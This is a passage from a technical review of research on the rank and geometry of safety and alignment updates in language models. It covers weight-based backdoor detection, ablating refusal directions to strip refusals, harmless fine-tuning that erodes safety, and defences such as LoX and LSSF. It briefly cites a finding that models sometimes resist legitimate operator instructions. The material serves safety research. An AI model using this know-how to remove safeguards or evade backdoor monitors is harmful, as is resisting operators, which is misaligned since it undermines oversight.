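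This is evidence against the idea that one or two directions contain the harmful change, although 256 directions are only about 5% of those in this model's largest square matrices. The experiment used one seed and measured behaviour, not the update's energy. An update can have a strong spike and still need hundreds of weaker directions to produce its full effect.

### What the strongest directions reveal

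The directions in an update are more informative than their number. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two weight updates in every layer. They record the range of cosines between the model's activations and each direction as it handles ordinary requests, and flag any request that produces a cosine outside that range.

This method needs no examples of the misbehaviour, and its false-alarm rate is easy to bound. If ordinary requests arrive in random order, the chance that the nth one sets a new highest or lowest value for a given direction is at most 2/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 monitored directions, so after 256,000 ordinary requests, the chance that the next one triggers a false alarm is at most 1%.

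Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors, hidden rules that remove a model's safety restrictions when a trigger appears in the prompt. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of the triggered conversations, with false-alarm rates below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, which they attribute to trigger words common in ordinary traffic. For three models trained to forget particular topics, it detected between 36% and 95% of requests about those topics.

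In one closely examined model, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was the twelfth strongest in its matrix. An auditor who kept only the top direction of that matrix would have discarded it.

They also audited the released versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model, and another language model described the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. About 5% of the descriptions for Qwen and Llama mentioned refusals. Others mentioned mathematics, poetry, emoji and prompts for image generators. The emoji finding matched behaviour, with Qwen using emoji in 50% of test answers where they would be appropriate, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

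Strong directions can thus reveal what a model learned, but most of what they revealed here was harmless. Some descriptions were also too vague to help, and for every model, about half or more of the descriptions included the word "multilingual". The audit can find only behaviour that occurs in the conversations, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them.

### Opposite updates have the same spectrum

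An update ΔW and its opposite −ΔW have the same singular values, so singular values alone, and any rank measure computed from them, cannot distinguish the two. But if adding a small update makes a model refuse more often, subtracting it will usually make the model refuse less often.

In DPO, for example, swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of the first gradient, so the first step towards preferring harmful answers has exactly the same singular values as the first step towards preferring safe ones. The two runs can diverge later, but the rank alone does not identify which one is harmful.

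Rank could still be a useful statistical clue if harmful training data tend to be more uniform than benign data. Backdoors are a favourable case because they often consist of one simple rule. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated 20 statistics from each rank-16 adapter, including its norms, the share of the update in its top direction and its spectral entropy. A classifier trained on 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters made no errors on 50 new adapters of each kind in each of three model families.

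Concentration distinguished harmful adapters from benign ones better than size did. On its own, the top direction's share had an average AUC of 0.75 to 0.83, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.61 for the overall norm. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. However, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports perfect separation from simple norm statistics, so researchers have to match adapters by size before attributing the separation to rank.

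This is the best evidence here that concentration can help to identify a harmful update, but it has limits. The classifier made no errors on 50 benign adapters, but its false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%, which would be high for a public site with thousands of adapters. It also needs labelled adapters for each model family and relies on the attacker not trying to evade it. The backdoor's output was a variant of the word "HACKED", which is harmless, so the classifier may have learned to recognise a simple inserted rule. This could be tested on adapters with an equally simple but benign rule.

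### Can an adapter's spectrum predict harmful compliance?

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) studied 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Ten were healthy and trained with SFT. Another 14 were trained with DPO on reversed preferences, eight to prefer harmful answers and six to prefer unhelpful ones. A classifier using the adapters' norms, rank measures and singular directions separated healthy adapters from altered ones without error on 11 held-out adapters.

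The adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones. Across the 24 SFT and DPO adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance.

This correlation may show only that the classifier can tell DPO from SFT, because every healthy adapter used SFT and every altered one in this comparison used DPO. If every DPO adapter complied more often than every SFT adapter, and the score contained no information beyond the training method, the expected rank correlation would be about 0.73. Paul also notes that the correlation mainly reflects the boundary between the two groups. The comparison has no control adapters trained using DPO with correctly ordered preferences.

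Comparing the two kinds of reversed preferences avoids this problem, and the classifier separated them perfectly too, but that test included only five adapters. All the DPO adapters shared a seed and settings, and those with the same objective differed mainly in the number of training steps. The classifier may therefore have detected a particular training run rather than a general sign of harmful training.

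The rank measures themselves were poor indicators of harm. In a pilot experiment, the average stable rank and entropy effective rank after 600 steps of harmful DPO were within 4% of the healthy averages, although behaviour differed most at that point. The classifier still worked because it used patterns across layers. In the main experiment, it gave features based on direction about ten times as much weight as features based on rank.

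Nghiem and colleagues obtained much lower error rates by tracking how activations moved during training along seven directions for traits such as honesty and harmlessness. They then trained a classifier on checkpoints whose misalignment they had already measured. On three new datasets, it missed 1.8% of misaligned checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others. A classifier that used only the overall norm of the adapter's update missed 50.2%, and one that used seven random activation directions missed 43.9%.

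That success required labelled examples, which Gupta's test was meant to avoid. The classifier's accuracy also depended on the model. Without recalibration, it missed every misaligned checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After refitting on labelled data from that model, it still missed 16.4% of them.

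## Does a low-rank change mean that alignment is easy to remove?

The argument that low rank makes alignment fragile has four steps:

1. Alignment training shifts a model's activations mostly along a few directions.
2. Those directions therefore produce the aligned behaviour.
3. Removing them therefore removes the behaviour.
4. Alignment is therefore fragile.

The measurements of activation shifts support the first claim, at least for the average shift. The rest needs evidence about behaviour. "Fragile" is also ambiguous, because someone with access to a model's internals might edit its activations as it runs or train it further, and a model can resist one but not the other.

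### What concentration guarantees

Concentration alone does imply that subtracting a few directions can remove most of the activation shift's energy. Let m be the shift on a prompt and P the projection onto the k strongest directions. Subtracting Pm from the aligned model's activation leaves a shift of (I − P)m. As Nakamura points out, if the k directions hold 95% of the energy, this subtraction removes 95% of it across the prompts used to find the directions.

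This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the remaining 5% of the energy still corresponds to a shift about 22% as long as the original. The share removed will also usually be lower on new prompts, because the directions were chosen to fit the old ones. Calculating m requires the base model, so anyone who can calculate it already has a model without the alignment training.

The guarantee also covers only energy. Suppose alignment shifts one activation by 10 and another by 1, and in later layers refusal depends only on the second. Removing the first direction would then remove 99% of the energy without affecting refusals, while removing the second would eliminate them.

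### Removing the measured directions

Nakamura removed the strongest directions of the format-matched shift from three aligned models and counted refusals on 100 new harmful prompts. As a control, Nakamura removed the same number of random directions.

| Refusal rate (%) | Nothing removed | Three measured directions removed | Three random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 80 | 94 |
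| Gemma-2-9B | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 54 | 95 |

The measured directions clearly matter more than random ones, so concentration is some guide to where to look. But eliminating most refusals required removing one direction in Gemma, about ten in Qwen and about twenty in Llama. Energy doesn't explain this difference. A single direction held about 80% of the shift's energy in both Llama and Gemma, yet after it was removed, Llama still refused 85% of the prompts and Gemma refused almost none.

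The order of the directions also predicts their effect poorly. In Llama, refusals fell to 80% with three directions removed, rose to 92% with five, and fell to 66% with ten and 10% with twenty. The confidence intervals for three and five directions overlap slightly, so the rise may be partly due to chance. Nakamura suggests that the model has redundant directions for refusal, but notes that the data don't rule out other explanations.

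This test removed more than the alignment shift, because it deleted the aligned model's whole component along each direction, including whatever the base model already had there. It shows that the directions are important for refusal, but not that refusal depends on the change alignment training made along them.

The refusal counts may also be a few points too high. Nakamura detected refusals by searching for 15 key phrases, and reports that a language model judge agreed on all 150 answers checked. But the paper describes seven answers that contained a refusal phrase but complied, which should have counted as disagreements.

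### Equal rank, different robustness

If low rank made a behaviour easy to remove, high rank should make it harder. Nakamura tested this on a toy network with 128 hidden units, trained on a yes-or-no task with an added safety rule that the network had to answer 0 whenever three of the inputs were all above 1. One version of the training included a penalty to push the activation shift into more directions.

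| Training | 95% energy rank, as a share of 128 | Safe answers before removal | After removing 40 directions | After removing 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.18 | 96% | 26% | 7% |
| Moderate rank penalty | 0.40 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Strong rank penalty | 0.40 | 71% | 10% | 14% |

The two networks trained with the penalty have the same measured rank, but one kept giving safe answers and the other stopped. The network with the strong penalty did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, despite having more than twice the rank. Nakamura concludes that rank is useful for diagnosis but not as a training target.

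The safe answer is always 0, so a network that has lost most of its information and answers 0 to everything would also score 100%. The rise from 86% to 100% after the removal suggests that something like this may have happened, and Nakamura doesn't report accuracy on the ordinary task afterward. The experiment is good evidence that rank doesn't predict the score, but weaker evidence that the robust network still applied its safety rule.

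In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison using three versions of the language model Llama 2 7B: the released chat model, one trained further with disturbances to its input embeddings, and one trained with disturbances to its internal activations. For each version, they measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts lay along its strongest direction. They then removed each version's own refusal direction and tested the modified model on 520 harmful requests.

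| Version | Share in the strongest direction | Requests still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed inputs | 44% | 38% |
| Released chat model | 49% | 20% |
| Disturbed activations | 54% | 17% |

The order fits the fragility argument, since the versions with more concentration are less robust. The sizes of the differences fit less well. Concentration differs by about five percentage points in both comparisons, but refusals nearly halve in one and show no clear change in the other, where the confidence intervals overlap. Three versions of one model are also too few to establish a trend.

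### Why repeated refusals concentrate the change

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, by Labunets, offers an explanation for why refusal is so concentrated. Safety datasets often contain thousands of refusals that begin the same way, such as with "I'm sorry", so training repeatedly pushes the model towards the same first token.

The argument starts with an exact result. Take N refusals and make a matrix with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. No refusal has two first tokens, so the columns are perpendicular, and a column for a token that appears c times has length √c. These lengths are the singular values. The total energy is N and the strongest direction has energy c_max, the count of the most common token, so

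stable rank = N / c_max = 1 / (frequency of the most common first token)

Suppose 80 out of 100 refusals begin with "I" and the other 20 each begin with a different word. There are 21 different openings, but the stable rank is 1.25. If there were four openings used 25 times each, the stable rank would be 4. Rare openings therefore add little to the stable rank when one opening is dominant.

The next step connects this matrix to training. At the model's last layer, the gradient for the first token of a refusal is

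g = Wp − w_r

where w_r is the vector that represents the target token r, the columns of W are the vectors for all tokens, and p is the model's predicted probabilities. If every refusal begins with the same token, the term −w_r is identical for every prompt, which pulls all the gradients towards one direction. The term Wp can strengthen or weaken this effect, so the lemma does not determine the stable rank of the gradients.

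Labunets tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B Instruct. In one experiment, the 80 harmful prompts stayed the same while the number of different openings in the target refusals varied from 1 to 16. More openings generally raised the stable rank of the gradients, which was about twice as high in the middle of the network as at the end. But the stable rank of the middle gradients ranged from 0.5 to 1.9 times that of the first-token matrix, so the lemma is only a rough guide to what happens inside the model.

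A second experiment compared sets of 80 harmful prompts. In some sets, the dataset's refusals began in more varied ways than in others. The more varied sets had activations with a higher stable rank, and removing one refusal direction reduced refusals slightly less on those sets. Every set used the same trained model and only the prompts differed, so this experiment can't show that varied training causes robustness.

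The third experiment did vary the training. Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different refusal openings in equal proportions. To make the comparison fair, Labunets tested each model when it first refused at least 60% of the questions. More openings led to a higher stable rank, and removing one direction reduced refusals less. The largest drop at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

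This is the most direct evidence that the rank of a refusal mechanism and its vulnerability can change together, but it covers only one small model, and on 40 questions the gap between 55 and 37.5 points would be only seven answers. Labunets estimated each refusal direction from the same prompts used to test it, which makes removal look more effective. The experiments also removed only one direction at a time. When a behaviour is spread over several directions, removing one will almost inevitably do less, but someone could remove several. Labunets says that varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence.

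The same paper reports an exception to this relationship in OLMo's released checkpoints. The refusal directions after SFT and after later stages were closely aligned, and their stable ranks largely overlapped. Yet removing the direction reduced refusals much less after SFT than after DPO or RL. The models differ in many ways, but this is another example of similar rank with different robustness.

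Other researchers have tried to build in redundancy. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that leaves several refusal directions active in the final model. In three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, adding any one of four to six directions reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 80%, but only two or three directions reduced it to below 10%. As with refusal cones, several directions that each cause refusal may still feed into one decision.

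Less concentration may also have drawbacks. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of teaching refusal in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They wanted refusal that didn't depend on a few fragile components, didn't reduce general ability, and could be corrected with small, targeted edits. No method achieved all three. The first and last goals conflict somewhat, because if a developer can correct a behaviour with a small edit, someone else may be able to remove it the same way.

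### Removal by further training

A model can also lose a behaviour through further fine-tuning, without projection. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on 100 ordinary, harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely rose from 6% to 75% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7% to 64% in Qwen2.5-7B. Training the models on 10,000 additional refusals beforehand lowered the starting share to zero, but the same 100 examples still raised it to 60% for Llama and 68% for Qwen.

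The damage to refusal is severe, but the fine-tuning was harsh enough to damage other abilities too. Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 69% to 55%, while Qwen's fell less, from 74% to 70%.

The loss was also easy to reverse, as ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that this recognition no longer leads to refusal. They also cut one Llama model's unsafe answers from 60% to 2% by starting its answers with a refusal phrase. That result is harder to interpret, because the same phrase might make the model refuse harmless requests too.

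Alignment might be easy to remove even if the update did not have low rank. Suppose alignment changed a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix by a full-rank update, and someone then fine-tuned it with a rank-32 adapter. The adapter can lower the rank of the total change by at most 32, leaving a rank of at least 4,064. It could not cancel the alignment update, but it might still stop the model refusing, for example by shifting the threshold at which a refusal begins.

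The rank of an adapter therefore gives no information about the rank of the change whose effects it reverses. It also doesn't measure how much the adapter can affect behaviour. In Drake and Eberstadt's largest model, lower-rank adapters caused more misalignment and shifted activations further along the misaligned direction.

Guo and colleagues used a rank-32 adapter in place of full fine-tuning on the same aligned Llama model. Unsafe answers reached only 2% after 100 examples, but 45% after 5,000. The alignment update was identical in both cases, so its rank can't explain the difference. The adapter's rank may not explain it either, because the training settings also differed.

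### Sensitive directions are not update directions

Guo and colleagues do describe safety as low-rank, but they mean the model's sensitivity to changes in its weights. They measure this with the Fisher information matrix F, which records how strongly a small change in each direction alters the model's output probabilities. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, write the damage from a small weight change Δθ as approximately

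½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

If F has an eigenvalue of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a step of the same length does 10,000 times as much damage in the first. The rank of the alignment update is the number of directions in which the weights moved during alignment. It can differ from the rank of F, which reflects how many directions would matter if the weights moved now. An update could change the weights in thousands of directions and leave a model that is highly sensitive in only a few.

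Guo and colleagues found that the strongest direction accounted for 49% of the sensitivity for refusal, compared with 27% for answering science questions. Each figure comes from 100 examples and counts only the 64 strongest directions. Springer and colleagues also used 100 examples. As with activation shifts, the rank cannot exceed the number of examples, so some of the apparent low rank results from the small sample. The comparison between refusal and science questions is more informative because both used the same number of examples.

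Even if safety is sensitive to weight changes in only a few directions, it isn't obvious why harmless training should move the weights in those directions. A random step in a space of n weights puts only about d/n of its squared length into any d chosen directions. For 100 sensitive directions among a billion weights, that is one part in ten million.

Springer and colleagues propose that training curves towards the sensitive directions even if it begins at right angles to them. Let g be the gradient at the start of fine-tuning and H the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short time t, the weights have moved by approximately

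−t g + ½ t² H g

If g has no component in the sensitive directions, the first term does no damage. But H g may have a component there, in which case movement in those directions grows as t² and the damage as t⁴. Doubling the training would cause 16 times as much damage, which could look like a sudden collapse.

This explains how harmless training might damage safety, but not how often it does. The result holds only early in training and assumes that H g points partly into the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues did not test that assumption because the calculation required too much compute, so the evidence does not show that the damage is inevitable.

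They did test whether F could identify harmful updates. In two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, a score based on F and the actual weight change mostly separated datasets that damaged safety from those that did less harm. One of the seven datasets was an exception, and the score did not work reliably for LoRA.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), a related study of forgetting, compared SFT with RL. Every method produced full-rank weight updates, but RL preserved earlier abilities much better, so rank did not explain the difference. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence on the new task, which measures how far the model's output probabilities had moved from the original's. In a small image classifier, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% and measures of activation change explained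 52% to 55%.

The relationship was weaker in language models, where KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. Both studies concern general abilities, not refusal, but they suggest that changes in a model's outputs can predict what it will lose better than the shape of its weight update can.

### Do models return to their pretrained behaviour?

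In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation for fragility that doesn't involve rank. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, because pretraining used much more data than alignment.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so better compression means a lower training loss. They consider a model trained on a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and an even smaller third dataset. As the third dataset grows, the model's fit to the other two gets worse at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 1,000 times faster than the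 fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

The theorem assumes the model is trained on all three datasets together, whereas developers align a model after pretraining it. It also assumes the data follow a particular distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call the theory's main limitation.

One of two tests of elasticity used three copies of a model, saved at different points in SFT. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different training texts, so the earlier copy's answers may simply have been easier to predict.

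In the second test, which is closer to the practical concern, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety declined faster during the unsafe training and ended up lower. The same happened when models were trained to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, so the effect isn't specific to safety. The initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

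Later evidence counts against a general tendency to revert. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) continued training aligned models on harmless data for a substantial number of tokens and found that they did not return to their pretrained level of alignment. Whatever the mix of pretraining data, the models generally stayed about as misaligned as they had been at the end of post-training. This result doesn't directly conflict with that of Ji and colleagues, whose second test used data that opposed the earlier training.

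How easily a safeguard can be removed may depend more on what it changes than on the rank of the change. Refusal training usually leaves a model's knowledge in place and teaches the model when not to use it, so a little more training can be enough to make the model use it again. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filtered information related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training meant to restore the missing knowledge. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore it either.

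A behaviour such as refusal may be hard to change with an instruction even if a hundred training examples can disrupt it. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) found that models sometimes stick to particular safety decisions when a legitimate operator instructs them otherwise, and that fine-tuning with LoRA increased this resistance in some conditions.

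## Can knowing the important directions help to preserve alignment?

A developer who knows which directions in a model's weights matter for safety could strengthen them before anyone fine-tunes the model, restore them afterwards, or prevent later training from changing them. Methods of the first two kinds greatly reduce harmful answers in many tests. It is less clear that they work by finding directions specific to safety, because the experiments don't include a random subspace of the same size as a control.

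### Strengthening the strongest directions

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, amplify part of the alignment update before releasing the model. They find the k strongest output directions of each matrix's alignment update ΔW and add an extra copy of the update along those directions:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α·P_k·ΔW

where P_k is the projection onto the k directions. With α = 1.25, these directions become 2.25 times as strong and the rest stay the same.

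They choose k by its effect on behaviour rather than from the spectrum. They add the strongest directions back to the base model until its rate of harmful answers is within one percentage point of the aligned model's. A Llama-2-7B model trained on 65,600 preference examples needed six directions per matrix, and the other models needed three. A few directions are therefore enough to make a base model refuse 100 plainly harmful requests, although resisting jailbreaks might take more.

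The table gives the percentage of the six-direction model's answers that were harmful after various kinds of fine-tuning. The last column is for a standard defence that mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

| Later fine-tuning data | No defence | LoX | Safety examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Dolly instructions | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Alpaca instructions | 32 | 9 | 4 |
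| Training in total obedience | 84 | 42 | 14 |
| Openly harmful examples | 63 | 9 | 57 |

LoX helped in every case and lowered mathematics accuracy by only 0.6 points. Unlike the other defence, it also works when the developer does not control the later training.

Other results are less encouraging. The 42% rate of harmful answers after obedience training is an average of three runs, which gave 12%, 38% and 77%. In a Llama model aligned with a third as much data, LoX raised the rate after obedience training from 69% to 81%. In two Mistral-7B models, it lowered the rate after Alpaca training by only 3 points, from 80% to 77% and from 69% to 66%. LoX also reduced the main model's helpfulness before any fine-tuning, from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale. Only answers with the maximum harmfulness score count as harmful, so a model can look safer because its answers are worse.

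Perin and colleagues compared using six directions with using 100, 500 or all directions, but they did not test random ones. Six worked best on Alpaca at every strength α tested, and 100 worked best on obedience training. However, using more directions at the same α also makes a larger change. Six directions at α = 1.25 add a change at most 0.48 times the size of the alignment update, and all directions at α = 0.5 add one 0.5 times its size. With these nearly equal changes, obedience training led to 42% harmful answers for six directions and 51% for all directions, a small gap compared with the spread between LoX runs.

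### Does fine-tuning reverse the safety directions?

Perin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting the strongest alignment directions. Their evidence is a pair of ratios:

R_align = ‖P_k·ΔW_align‖ / ‖ΔW_align‖

R_ft = ‖P_k(ΔW_align + ΔW_ft)‖ / ‖ΔW_align + ΔW_ft‖

R_align is the share of the alignment update's norm that lies in the safety subspace. R_ft is the same share for the total change from the base model after fine-tuning on mathematics. Squaring either ratio gives the share of energy in the subspace. R_ft was lower than R_align in every model, and models that kept more of the original ratio tended to stay safer.

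But the ratio would fall even if fine-tuning left the alignment update intact, because any unrelated change increases the denominator. A random update puts about k/m of its energy into any k of m output directions. If it has 2.1 times the energy of the alignment update, the new ratio should satisfy

R_ft² = (R_align² + 2.1·k/m) / 3.1

The table compares this prediction with the measurements for the six-direction model, with k/m averaged over the types of matrix in Llama-2-7B.

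| Directions k | Before fine-tuning | After, measured | After, predicted for a random update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.223 |
| 100 | 0.610 | 0.369 | 0.365 |
| 500 | 0.805 | 0.531 | 0.526 |
| 2,000 | 0.964 | 0.757 | 0.755 |

One fitted number reproduces all four measurements to within 0.005. For the model with the least alignment data, the same formula fits nearly as well if the later update has about five times the energy of the alignment update. The falling ratio is therefore not evidence that fine-tuning reversed the safety directions. The safer models may just have had larger alignment updates relative to the later training.

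### Restoring safety afterwards

Abro and Tahir's spectral repair restores refusals by deleting weak directions from a later update. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, instead add a safety component to the fine-tuned weights. They train an unsafe copy of the aligned model and subtract its weights from the aligned weights to get a safety vector δ. They then add back only the part of δ that lies in a chosen subspace:

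θ_restored = θ_fine-tuned + α·P·δ

Zhou and colleagues compute the subspace from activations. They run the aligned model on 128 harmful requests paired with refusals and find the strongest directions in each matrix's output. A direction with energy share p contributes −p ln p to the entropy of the spectrum. They keep directions, strongest first, until these contributions reach a set fraction of the total entropy, such as 90%.

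This entropy rule can keep many more directions than an energy rank would. Suppose one direction holds 90% of the energy and 100 others share the rest equally. The 90% energy rank is 1, but the entropy rule keeps 90 directions, because one dominant direction contributes little entropy. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shares of directions kept in two matrices of the same layer differed by more than 30 percentage points, so at least one matrix kept over 30% of its directions, which is "low-rank" only in a loose sense.

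The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after full fine-tuning on medical questions with some harmful examples mixed in. The middle columns give the percentage of requests in each of three test sets that the model failed to refuse. BLEU measures how closely its medical answers match reference answers.

| Method | AdvBench | HarmfulQA | CATQA | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89 | 51 | 88 | 0.44 |
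| VLGuard: add safety examples | 2 | 38 | 66 | 0.42 |
| Lisa: alternate task and safety training | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.21 |
| RESTA: add back the safety vector without the projection | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.18 |
| LSSF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |

LSSF gave the best combination of safety and medical performance, and did similarly well on Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison with RESTA suggests that discarding part of the safety vector helps, but the two methods also differ in the size of the change they add. Size matters, since Zhou and colleagues could make up for a much smaller subspace by giving its directions more weight.

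A second experiment is better evidence that safety and general ability can be separated. Extra training on jailbreaks raised Llama's refusal rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98%, but cut its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 68% to 20% and its instruction-following score from 82% to 35%. Adding only the projected part of the same update to the original model gave the same 98% refusal rate and left both other scores intact. Deleting random entries of the update and enlarging the rest left the reasoning score at 20% and the instruction-following score at 46%.

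The experiment doesn't show that the chosen directions are specific to safety. Projection shrinks the update, and shrinking it evenly might also have preserved the model's abilities. Zhou and colleagues did not test a random subspace or one derived from harmless requests. The harmless-request control matters because the strongest directions in a model's activations on harmful requests also carry grammar, topic and other information the model needs to process text.

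### Keeping later training out

A developer who controls the later training can remove its component along the safety directions, replacing an update ΔW with (I − P)ΔW. Null-space methods put the constraint on the inputs instead. Let the columns of X be a matrix's input activations on a set of harmful requests. The method allows only updates that satisfy

ΔW·X = 0

The matrix then produces the same output as before on those requests. If every matrix satisfies the constraint and nothing else in the model changes, each layer passes the same activations to the next, so the model's responses to those requests can't change. Springer and colleagues cite *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), which introduced the GuardSpace method, as an example of this kind of defence.

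The exact constraint quickly becomes too strict. Two hundred requests of 21 tokens each supply 4,200 activations, enough to span a 4,096-dimensional space and rule out every update. The developer therefore has to choose a rank again and protect only the strongest directions of X. Protection is then approximate, and how well it extends to a new request depends on how much of that request's activations lies in the protected directions.

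### Training safety in at low rank

Confining safety training to a few directions from the start could also protect a model's other abilities. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning on refusals made the models safer but worse at mathematics, science and programming, an effect known as the safety tax. LoRA made them about as safe and largely preserved their reasoning.

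On the 14-billion-parameter model, rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance of all the ranks Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried. Full fine-tuning of the same model produced updates with stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers, which they call high. But a square noise matrix of that model's width would have a stable rank of 1,280, so these updates are still very concentrated. The training data consisted of direct refusals, and the tests included no jailbreaks. The varied-openings experiments suggest that more diverse refusals might need more directions.

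Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the result with a linear model. A matrix W starts at Θ_base, which solves an old task, and then learns a new task with solution Θ_new. The two tasks depend on different input directions. Inputs for the new task also contain faint noise along the old task's directions, where the correct output is zero. Full fine-tuning can reduce its loss slightly by erasing W's response to that noise, which also erases its solution to the old task.

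LoRA has only r directions to spend. It first spends them on the new task, where the signal is strong, and uses any left over to erase the strongest directions of the old one. If the new task has rank q and r is at least q, then

loss on the old task / loss from forgetting it completely ≤ (r − q) / stable rank of Θ_base

apart from a small term that vanishes with the noise. For example, suppose the new task has rank 1 and the adapter has rank 8, leaving seven spare directions. The bound is 7% if the old task has a stable rank of 100, but 70% if it has a stable rank of 10. Too small a rank has the opposite problem, as the new task's loss is at least 1 − r/s of its maximum when its stable rank s exceeds r. The rank budget should therefore match the dimension of the new task, and a mistake costs less when the old ability uses many directions.

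To test the theory, they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to refuse and measured how well it still followed instructions. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between the two. They suggest that following instructions uses fewer dimensions than reasoning, but they did not measure how many either one uses. The model was also much smaller than the reasoning models.

Results for larger instruction-tuned models count against this explanation. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three such models on safe answers to jailbreaks. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded on one test, then the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

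| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 70.4 | 18.3 / 54.5 | 56.7 / 56.8 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1 / 67.2 | 0.1 / 9.3 | 0.0 / 6.3 |
| Full, safety and general data | 16.3 / 68.8 | 15.3 / 63.4 | 29.4 / 55.5 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8 / 69.5 | 0.5 / 53.5 | 7.2 / 53.4 |

LoRA gave strong protection and lowered MMLU scores by 1 to 3.4 points. Mou and colleagues found that models fully trained on safety data often refused harmless requests, so the collapse under full training may reflect refusals rather than lost knowledge. LoRA was less effective with DPO, where 11% to 40% of jailbreaks still succeeded.

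Mou and colleagues tried ranks of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 and found that rank made only a slight difference. Very small ranks reduced general ability somewhat more, and very large ones gave less safety. This is roughly the opposite of what the linear theory predicts.

They attribute LoRA's success to its updates being nearly orthogonal to the original weights. The largest cosine between the top eight input directions of a LoRA update and those of the original weights was typically below 0.1, compared with over 0.4 for full fine-tuning. But random directions would give a similar result, with a largest cosine of about 0.06 across all the matrices of a model this size. The test also covers only eight of the original matrix's input directions. If that matrix has full rank, its directions span the whole input space, and no update can be orthogonal to all of them.

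### Are these directions specific to safety?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) object that the strongest alignment directions affect useful and harmful behaviour alike. They tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Unlike the studies of LoX and LSSF, theirs included two random controls, one using random directions from the alignment update and the other using directions from a random matrix.

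Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models separately on mathematics and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the alignment directions. The energy of both updates was spread evenly rather than concentrated in those directions. Yet keeping the alignment directions generally preserved more of the mathematics gain and more of the harm than keeping random ones. They conclude that any training has a large effect in the alignment directions.

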